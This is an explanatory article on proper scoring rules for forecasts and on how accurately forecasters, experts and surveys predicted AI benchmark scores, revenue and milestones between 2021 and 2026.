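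The two scores can therefore rank people differently. Suppose Ana gave probabilities of 90% and 1% to two events that both happened, and Ben gave 25% to each. Ana has the better total Brier score (0.99 against 1.13) but the worse total surprisal (6.8 bits against 4.0). *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) explains that different scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences.

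### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

Hypermind typically uses a proper scoring rule. A proper rule is strictly proper if any answer other than the forecaster's true belief has a worse expected score. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper.

Suppose that someone thinks an event has a 70% chance. If they report 70%, they expect a Brier penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Reporting 100% raises the expected penalty to 0.30, and retreating to 50% raises it to 0.25. In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of:

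(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only if the forecaster reports what they believe. The second term reflects the uncertainty of the event, which they cannot reduce by changing their answer. With the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects 0.88 bits of surprise after reporting 70%, and 2.0 bits after reporting 99%.

If the organiser scores predictions by the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, without squaring it, the rule encourages people to exaggerate. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

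Gneiting and Raftery found the same problem in 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. They turned each set of weather model runs into a bell curve and looked for the width that gave the best average score under each of six rules. The actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread among the runs. Under the four proper rules, the best curves were between 1.62 and 2.41 times as wide as the spread. Under the two improper rules, which simply rewarded a high probability at or near the observed pressure, the best curves were 0.05 and 0.02 times as wide, so a forecaster would have scored best by pretending to be nearly certain.

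Adjusting a proper rule can make it improper. Organisers often want to show how much better someone did than a reference forecast, such as one that assumes no change. Subtracting the reference score keeps the rule proper, because the forecaster's report can't change that score. Dividing the difference by the gap between the reference score and a perfect score gives what meteorologists call a skill score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, although with the Brier version, forecasters gain almost nothing by misreporting when there are many independent questions.

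### Scoring ranges and full distributions

A result y falls at percentile 100 × F(y) of a forecast, where F(y) is the probability the forecaster gave to results no higher than y. Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the results a year later fell at his 41st percentile on MATH and his 66th on MMLU, so he had slightly overestimated the MATH result and underestimated the MMLU result. Percentiles have no units, so they are convenient for detecting bias across unrelated questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an Open Philanthropy analysis (Prieto, 2023), used them this way after reversing the questions on which a lower number meant faster progress.

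A result's percentile within a forecast does not measure how informative the forecast was. Suppose one forecaster gave a bell curve centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and another gave one centred on 45% with a standard deviation of 22 points. A result of 50.5% is at the 60th percentile of both, but the first forecast was far more useful. Steinhardt judged Hypermind's MATH forecast for 2023 better than his own because it was narrower and still contained the result.

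The interval score takes both width and accuracy into account. For a central interval from l to u, where α is the probability left outside it, the penalty is:

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside the interval)

An 80% interval leaves out 20%, so α is 0.2 and 2/α is 10. If a forecaster gives 40 to 70 and the result is 82, the width adds 30 to the score and the 12 points outside, multiplied by 10, add 120, for a total of 150. A forecaster who gave 30 to 90 scores 60, the width alone, because the result falls inside. The narrower interval would have had the lower, better score for any result between 37 and 73.

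The factor of 10 rewards an honest interval. Raising the upper end by one point adds a penalty of 1 for certain and avoids a penalty of 10 if the result lies beyond it. This is worthwhile only if the chance of such a result is above 10%, so the forecaster does best by stopping at the 90th percentile, where an honest 80% interval ends. The same argument applies to the lower end.

Checking how often intervals contain the result, and how wide they are on average, is not enough to judge a forecasting method. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts by each of three methods, and each method's 95% intervals contained the result about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals, averaging 3.79 units, scored 10.64, while another, averaging 4.00 units, scored 9.55 (lower is better). The first method's average width was low because its intervals shrank to almost nothing when uncertainty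 was greatest.

Interval scores are in the units of the question, so a score in percentage points should not be averaged with one in billions of dollars. Scores for 50% and 90% intervals are not comparable either, and some works, including *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), rescale the formula. For panels such as LEAP that collect separate percentiles, organisers can score each one. If someone's 75th percentile is below the outcome, the penalty is 0.75 for every point of the gap, and if it is above, the penalty is 0.25 per point. Parry and colleagues ranked their respondents with a percentile score of this general type.

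The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at or above the result and 0 when it is below. At each possible threshold x, the formula takes the Brier score for the question "will the result be x or less?", and the integral adds these up. The total is in the same units as the result and equals the absolute error for a single-number forecast, so it can compare people who gave distributions with people who gave single numbers. Suppose three forecasters expected 60% and the result was 82%. The one who gave only the number scores 22. One who gave a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points scores 16.5, and one whose standard deviation was 20 points scores 13.5. If the result had been exactly 60%, their scores would have been 0, 2.3 and 4.7.

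The logarithmic score also works for distributions, but it uses the height of the forecast curve at the result instead of a probability. For bell curves, the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the centre, whereas the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the distance, as Gneiting points out. One extreme result can therefore dominate an average of logarithmic scores. This is appropriate if the aim is to find out who took an extreme result seriously, but risky if the form did not let people describe the edges of their distributions. The CRPS depends less on those edges.

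A logarithmic score for a distribution is hard to interpret on its own, because the height of the curve depends on the units. A height of 0.04 per percentage point becomes 4 if scores run from 0 to 1, which changes the logarithm from −3.2 to 1.4. Metaculus solves this by comparing each forecast with a flat distribution over the allowed range. In Prieto's data on AI questions, about 70% of the aggregate forecasts beat the flat distribution. The aggregate forecasts scored 0.70 on average, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site, but the AI questions may have been harder. Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing forecasters only on the same set of questions, unless the analyst can separate skill from difficulty.

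### What saturation does to a score

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its maximum that it can hardly measure further progress. This limits how large an underestimate can look. If the baseline is 80% and the forecast is 95%, the result can exceed the forecast by at most 5 points, and the gain ratio cannot exceed 1.33, however capable the new system is. The ceiling doesn't limit overestimates in this way, so average errors on nearly saturated benchmarks make forecasters look more optimistic than they would on harder tests.

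The real maximum may be below 100%, because some tasks have wrong answers or impossible instructions. Epoch AI cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, and 87% is the share that at least one model solved in its own runs. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88% and the result was 80.9%. The error in points is the same whatever the maximum, but the error in log-odds is not. If C is the maximum, the odds become y / (C − y):

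| Assumed maximum | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −7.1 | −0.55 |
| 95% | −7.1 | −0.78 |
| 90% | −7.1 | −1.60 |

An assumption about faulty tasks can almost triple the measured miss, and a forecast above the true maximum score has no log-odds. Near saturation, it is safer to report the miss in percentage points along with the number of tasks that remain unsolved, and to use a harder benchmark for the next forecast.

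### What measurement error does to a score

A test with few tasks gives a rough estimate of what a system can do. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error of a score y is approximately √(y(1 − y)/n), where n is the number of tasks. The 33% score on LiveCodeBench Pro came from 15 problems, so its standard error is about 12 points. A forecaster who missed it by 10 points may have judged the model's ability correctly. Time horizons have a similar problem, and the AI Futures Project expects them to become harder to measure as AI systems improve.

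Forecasters are predicting the measured result, so they should allow for this noise. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about a system's true ability has a standard deviation of 3 points and the test has a standard error of 4. If the two are independent, the forecast should have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5. A result 8 points above the median is then at the 95th percentile. If the forecaster ignores the noise, the same result is above the 99th percentile and looks like a serious misjudgement.

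Noise affects some measures more than others. In the laboratory trial for which Parry and colleagues collected forecasts, 5.2% of the novices with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core tasks. With 153 participants, that is roughly four people against five if the groups were about equal in size. The median forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without it, a difference of 15 points and a ratio of 2.25. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −9 to +6 points, which excludes the forecast of 15. The interval for the true ratio runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, which includes the forecast of 2.25. The trial was therefore large enough to show that the forecast difference was too large, but too small to test the forecast ratio.

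Average scores are also uncertain when there are few questions, as *Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) notes. A forecaster who leads by a small margin over five benchmarks may just have been lucky.

### Choosing a measure

If organisers publish the baseline, the full forecast and the result, readers can calculate any of these scores themselves. Which score to use as the headline figure depends mainly on the type of question and what the forecasters recorded.

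| Question | Suitable measure | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score between about 20% and 80% | Error in percentage points | Give the baseline as well |
| Benchmark score near 0 or 100% | Error in log-odds | Check the number of tasks and the true maximum |
| Pace of progress since a known starting point | Actual gain divided by predicted gain | Avoid it if the predicted gain is small or the baseline is uncertain |
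| Revenue, computing power or time horizon | Ratio of result to forecast | Avoid it if the result is close to zero or very noisy |
| When a system will reach a threshold | Months early or late | Include thresholds that no system has reached yet |
| Whether an event will happen | Brier score, or surprisal if low probabilities matter | Fix the definition of the event in advance |
| A range with a stated probability | Interval score | Compare only ranges with the same probability |
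| A full distribution | CRPS, or logarithmic score if extreme results matter | Compare forecasters on the same questions |
| Bias across questions in different units | Percentile of the result | Reverse questions where lower numbers mean faster progress |

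## How far off were the benchmark forecasts made in 2021 and 2022?

In July 2021, a month before Steinhardt opened his contest, a review of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated the pace of progress. Open Philanthropy later summarised that review and analysed a small Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020, which showed no bias in either direction. Forecasters who checked the record in 2021 would have found no reason to raise their predictions. Over the next two years, language models improved much faster than forecasters expected, and the language and mathematics tests in these forecasts are now too easy for the best systems.

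### The first year of the Hypermind contest

Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark's prize pool covered all four dates, with larger payouts for the later ones. Besides MATH, the contest used MMLU, whose questions run from high school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks tested vision. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a system can recognise small pictures that have been subtly altered to fool it, and Something Something v2 tests whether it can recognise what people are doing in short videos.

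| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The MMLU and MATH results were both far out in the upper tail of the forecasts. The results on the two vision benchmarks differed somewhat from the median forecasts but were within the range that the forecasters had considered possible. Overall, the forecasters underestimated language models and slightly overestimated progress in making image classifiers robust.

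The MMLU forecast missed by much less than the MATH forecast. The best MMLU score in 2021 was 44%, and the actual gain from there was about 1.8 times the predicted gain, compared with 7.5 times on MATH.

The low forecast for MATH matched what the benchmark's creators had written when they released it. Ajeya Cotra (2023) recounts in *Language models surprised us* that they had found accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. The problems also looked hard for people, since the computer science undergraduates who tried them scored between 40% and 90%. Matthew Barnett, who read through the dataset, objected in a comment that many of the problems were routine. The students had one hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand, so their scores may have made the benchmark seem harder than it was.

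Almost the whole rise on MATH then came from a single paper, which introduced Minerva, a language model trained further on mathematical text. According to Cotra, the best previously published score was still about 7%, but the Minerva paper also mentioned an unpublished result of about 20%. The forecasters had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely. If that unpublished result was already some months old, people who relied on published scores were starting from an outdated figure.

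A jump of this size had happened before. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. A reader raised this example only after the MATH result was known, but anyone could have looked it up in 2021. It suggests that when few people have tried to solve a benchmark, a low score is weak evidence of how hard the benchmark will be, and forecasts should cover a wide range.

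Another group was also too cautious, so the forecasters' lack of effort and Hypermind's restrictive form may not fully explain the errors. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a team with a good forecasting record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Its members used a tool that let them draw any distribution. They gave only about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, and Minerva reached that score in 2022.

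### The second year

On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best scores a year later, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, were well inside his distributions. The Metaculus aggregate from the same day was close to his forecast but implied slightly faster progress. His larger error was underestimating the MMLU score, so he judged that Metaculus had done slightly better.

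Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August, four weeks longer than Steinhardt, and could have read his forecasts. They did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had warned in July 2022 that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because he calculated that combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would give a score of 74.2%. He was right, but his warning was far too mild, since OpenAI's GPT-4 beat his 74.2% by 12 points.

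Two good forecasts are weak evidence of skill. Steinhardt also had an easier task than the people who forecast in 2021, because he started after Minerva had sharply raised the MATH record. The record rose by 43 points in the contest's first year and by 19 in the second.

He also changed his mind about his fellow AI researchers. In 2022 he had thought they were worse than generalists at predicting benchmarks, but in 2023 he thought those who had made forecasts were better. He suggested that researchers who volunteer a forecast may be more accurate than those who don't. He also thought people take more care over a written forecast with a little money at stake than over the informal remarks behind his earlier opinion.

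### The forecasts for 2024 and 2025

In 2021, forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be 52% in June 2025, the last date they forecast. The record was already 69.6% in June 2023, so their forecast was certain to be at least 17 points too low. Steinhardt had not been sure in 2021 that his own range for June 2025 would even reach 50%.

By 2023, MMLU left little room for another large underestimate, because GPT-4 scored 3.4 points below 89.8%, the estimated level of a human expert in each subject.

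We can no longer learn much about the best AI systems from MATH and MMLU. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, which announced its result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI said the best human solvers take about one minute on a MATH problem and about 100 minutes on an Olympiad problem. Stanford's 2026 review of the field found that AI models now score above the human baseline on competition-level mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*.

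### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters first underestimated progress on MATH and then revised their answers was much larger than Steinhardt's contest. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts answered 172 questions about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants explained their forecasts and then spent four months trying to persuade one another, with rewards for sharing their best arguments.

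The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the first 38 questions to resolve. Three of them concerned benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. A fourth concerned the Olympiad. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
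| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

For the three benchmarks, the figures are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, the actual scores fell at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts' forecasts, all above the median but none remarkable on its own. They fell at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' forecasts, so the superforecasters underestimated the scores more seriously. Only the Olympiad result was a real surprise to both groups.

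The experts gave each outcome at least twice the probability the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the evidence is much weaker than that because better language models helped produce all four outcomes.

Steinhardt had reached a similar view in August 2023, before the questions about 2024 resolved. He used the latest Metaculus forecast as a stand-in for the truth and calculated the probability that the 2024 scores would exceed each group's 95th percentile. For a well-calibrated forecast, this probability would be 5%. It was 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters, and 15% and 30% for the AI experts. The experts' median for MATH was 80%, almost the same as his 80.7%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, compared with their 95%. For his own forecast, the probability was 7%. He attributed the difference to practice, because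 inexperienced forecasters tend to make their ranges too narrow.

Discussion helped the superforecasters with MATH, but it may have made the experts worse at predicting the cost of training. In their final forecasts, both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Cotra's article, pointed out that the experts' forecasts were much higher before the discussion, and he thought even those looked too low. Participants had argued that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that companies were cutting budgets, and that better algorithms and cheaper computing would offset the growth of models. Cotra expected the largest run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

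On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic. They predicted the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured, in millions of tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

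The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology, as well as knowledge of AI. But AI experts and carbon capture experts are mostly different people, so the two groups may have expected faster progress for unrelated reasons.

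Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a far larger gain than choosing one group over the other would have given.

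The organisers had hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%, and neither group changed the other's views much. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was significant. This is a weak test of whether people who forecast AI well hold different views on AI risk, because the accuracy scores mixed AI with climate, weapons and other subjects. One of the questions due in 2030 may be more revealing. It is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

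### The Olympiad bet

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had recorded a disagreement about the Olympiad before the tournament began. In late 2021 they were arguing about how abruptly AI would improve, and they wanted a question that would resolve soon and on which their views led to different predictions. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

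Christiano also wrote down in advance how much each result should count. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, which is worth one bit of evidence:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If no AI won gold, Christiano would have been closer, but only slightly:

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13

Christiano first wrote that observers who had trusted the two men equally should then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano in the first case, and Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky in the second. A reader objected that this was far too strong, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote.

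Systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano accepted that he had lost. His surprisal was 3.6 bits and Yudkowsky's was 2.6, compared with 5.4 for the tournament's superforecasters. Yudkowsky had therefore also thought the event unlikely, even though he won the bet. The probability on a play-money market that another reader set up was much higher at first. Someone reported betting it down from 58% to 40%, but a market that one person can move by 18 points is a poor measure of what a crowd believes.

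The outcome of the bet depended partly on luck. Christiano had worried that an AI would get four attempts, and that in one of them enough of the six problems might suit a machine. So he also made a more confident prediction, that an AI had less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. He thought a bronze or silver medal was much more likely than gold, at perhaps 20%, and said that such a result would not change his views.

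The 2025 contest turned out much as he had feared. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where the hardest problems rate 50. Both companies' systems solved the same five problems, rated from 5 to 25, which was just enough for gold. Neither solved the sixth, which was rated 50. Only one earlier contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. A Google system had solved a problem rated 30 in another competition that spring, and AlphaProof, an earlier Google system, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad.

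Epoch AI concluded that the medals showed greater reliability more than any new ability. OpenAI's system worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and both companies' systems produced five complete proofs with only one submission each. That is an achievement, and forecasters who gave gold a low probability were wrong, but how hard gold was to win depended on that year's problems. With one more hard problem and one fewer easy one, the same systems might have missed gold, and the same forecasts would have looked sound.

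### Surveys of AI researchers

Few AI researchers took part in any of these exercises. The best record of what the wider field expected comes from surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, she asked people who published at leading AI conferences to estimate when AI would be able to do each task on a list. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the last two rounds, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents.

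Some of these milestones came well before the expected dates. Cotra's example is writing simple Python code, such as a program that sorts a list. The researchers asked in 2016 expected AI systems to do this around 2026, but they could do it in 2021. The 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, because progress was slower than expected in games and robotics and faster than expected in language and programming.

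The 2022 survey was less accurate on language. It closed on 3 August, less than four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents expected it to take years for AI to write a good high school history essay or answer factual questions better than an expert with a search engine. Cotra judges that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a system to do it in less than a year. By that definition, both tasks were already feasible when the respondents answered, which makes their error larger than it first appears.

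The 2023 respondents were especially cautious about mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem, which puts the mathematical milestones in the mid-2040s at the earliest. AlphaProof and a companion system reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad in the summer of 2024. The run of AI proofs in 2026 came about two decades earlier than the respondents had forecast.

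The surveys also asked when machines would outperform people at everything. One version of the question asked about every task, and another asked about every occupation. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

| Question | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

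The predicted date for AI to do all tasks moved one year earlier between the first two surveys and 13 years earlier between the next two. The researchers seem to have been reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were released before the third survey. Their forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average date moved one year earlier. Because the surveys were about 14 months apart, the average expected wait fell by a little over two years.

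However, the predicted dates for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey had moved later, and only three had moved earlier. Some of this is unavoidable, since a respondent who thinks a task is still out of reach can't name a year that has already passed. But the list included tasks that AI systems could arguably already do, so some respondents may not have known what existing systems could do.

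The wording of the questions changed the answers more than seven years of AI progress did. Half the respondents gave the year in which they expected a 50% chance of success, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. In 2023, the first method gave an estimate of 17 years until machines outperform people at every task, and the second gave 34 years. Forecasts for all tasks and all occupations differed by about 70 years, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues count these differences as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. The changes between survey rounds are more trustworthy than the dates, because the wording stayed almost the same. The 2023 survey covered more conferences than the previous one, but respondents from the original two conferences had similar opinions to everyone else.

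Cotra also collected remarks by researchers who had not registered a forecast. Yoshua Bengio, for example, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he and many others had been surprised by ChatGPT and similar systems. Such admissions are fairly believable, since hindsight bias tends to make people underestimate how surprised they were. But they do not show what the speaker had expected, and researchers who were not surprised may have had less reason to mention it.

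Grace's group also ran a 2024 survey. Grace said in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in reply to a question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. The paper her group published that October covers only 2022 and 2023.

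## Were the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 more accurate?

Forecasters predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025 far more accurately than they had in 2021 and 2022. They did worse on revenue and risk ratings. AI systems approached or overtook some of the forecasts for 2026 within weeks.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest collected its forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) counted 421 respondents after filtering the data. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, so the sample was far from random. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such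 as human extinction.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value shown | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench score | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified score | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench score | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld score | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath score | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Will OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating rise to medium? | Low | 60% | Yes |
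| Will its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rise to high? | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| Will its persuasion rating rise to high? | Medium | 40% | None (OpenAI dropped the category) |
| Will its model autonomy rating rise to medium? | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | 0.38% to 0.45% | 2% | about 0.625% |

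The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where the score rose by 47 points, 1.7 times the expected 27. That ratio is close to the 1.8 for MMLU in 2022 and far below the 7.5 for MATH. Unlike the Cybench forecast, the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high.

Better baselines might have reduced both errors. The organisers gave 35% as the Cybench record because they did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have predicted 72% and halved the error. On SWE-bench Verified, Binksmith and colleagues later rejected the updated baseline of 71.7% because o3 had five attempts at each problem and the question allowed only one. The best valid score in December 2024 was 62%, so respondents who used 71.7% started almost ten points too high.

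The RE-Bench forecast appears nearly perfect but may have been slightly less accurate. The result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which attempted only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher.

Some respondents also gave 80% prediction intervals. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the result. The average was 81%, almost exactly the 80% that good calibration requires. Epoch AI may have calculated the OSWorld figure before it corrected that result. Respondents who gave intervals may have been more careful than the rest, but only 58% of their revenue intervals contained the result.

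Many respondents had assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the corrected baseline. The background notes included a reason to forecast more revenue. OpenAI had projected $11.6 billion for 2025 as a whole, so its annualised rate in December would have to be higher, and the median forecast of $16 billion left little for the other two companies. Respondents overestimated public concern, and some predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast such real-world effects less well partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from.

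The forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings look mediocre. The three that could be scored have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Without the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, the average would be a respectable 0.14, and the decision to score that question is debatable. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues planned to leave it unsettled because OpenAI had replaced the framework that defined the rating. The organisers later settled it as "yes", and Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition.

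Respondents who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who gave later dates, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The year's benchmark results therefore provided little evidence about which group had the better long-term view.

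### Before and after o3

In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 24% on FrontierMath, which was already higher than the median that earlier respondents had predicted for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement predicted much higher scores and overshot.

Epoch AI puts the earlier median around "30%" below the result and the later one around 10% above it. The first figure must be in percentage points, because a forecast 30% smaller than the result would have been 28%, which o3 had not yet exceeded. If both figures are in points, the medians were roughly 11% and 51%. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right because it combined a group that guessed far too low with a larger group that guessed too high.

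Epoch AI's analysis contains the same error as the later respondents' forecasts. In May 2025 it forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and described even 75% as not unreasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a system that mastered both would score 75%. But these levels do not neatly separate the problems that AI can solve from those it can't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The analysis also gave too much weight to the jump from 2% to 24%, as its author admitted. FrontierMath was less than two months old when o3 appeared, and the first serious attempt at a new benchmark can produce a jump that nobody repeats the following year.

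### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* and estimated that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. SWE-bench scores and OpenAI's valuation were behind the predictions, but OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. *AI 2027* was therefore much more accurate on revenue than the AI Digest respondents were, although it covered one company instead of three and was written with a few more months of data.

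The grade for time horizons depends on which predicted curve is used. The graph that the group shared in 2025 contained an error. The time horizon at 80% success grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the group's 2025 model without the error. The lower figure is the better grade for the public prediction because readers saw that curve, while the higher one is more useful for judging the model behind it.

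The group also judged most of its descriptions of 2025 to be accurate, including the prediction that AI agents for everyday computer tasks would struggle to find regular users. This is weaker evidence than the numbers, because the group graded its own text without setting rules in advance. It also recorded some errors. In the scenario, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group estimated the real lead at zero to two months. A reader pointed out that the group had not said which company it thought was leading.

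The scenario places the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, this move would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The AI Futures Project's members had become more cautious over the course of 2025, but in 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI system counts as an automated coder if a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland had decided that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo was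 also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only slight changes in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Three months later, the forecasts moved much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

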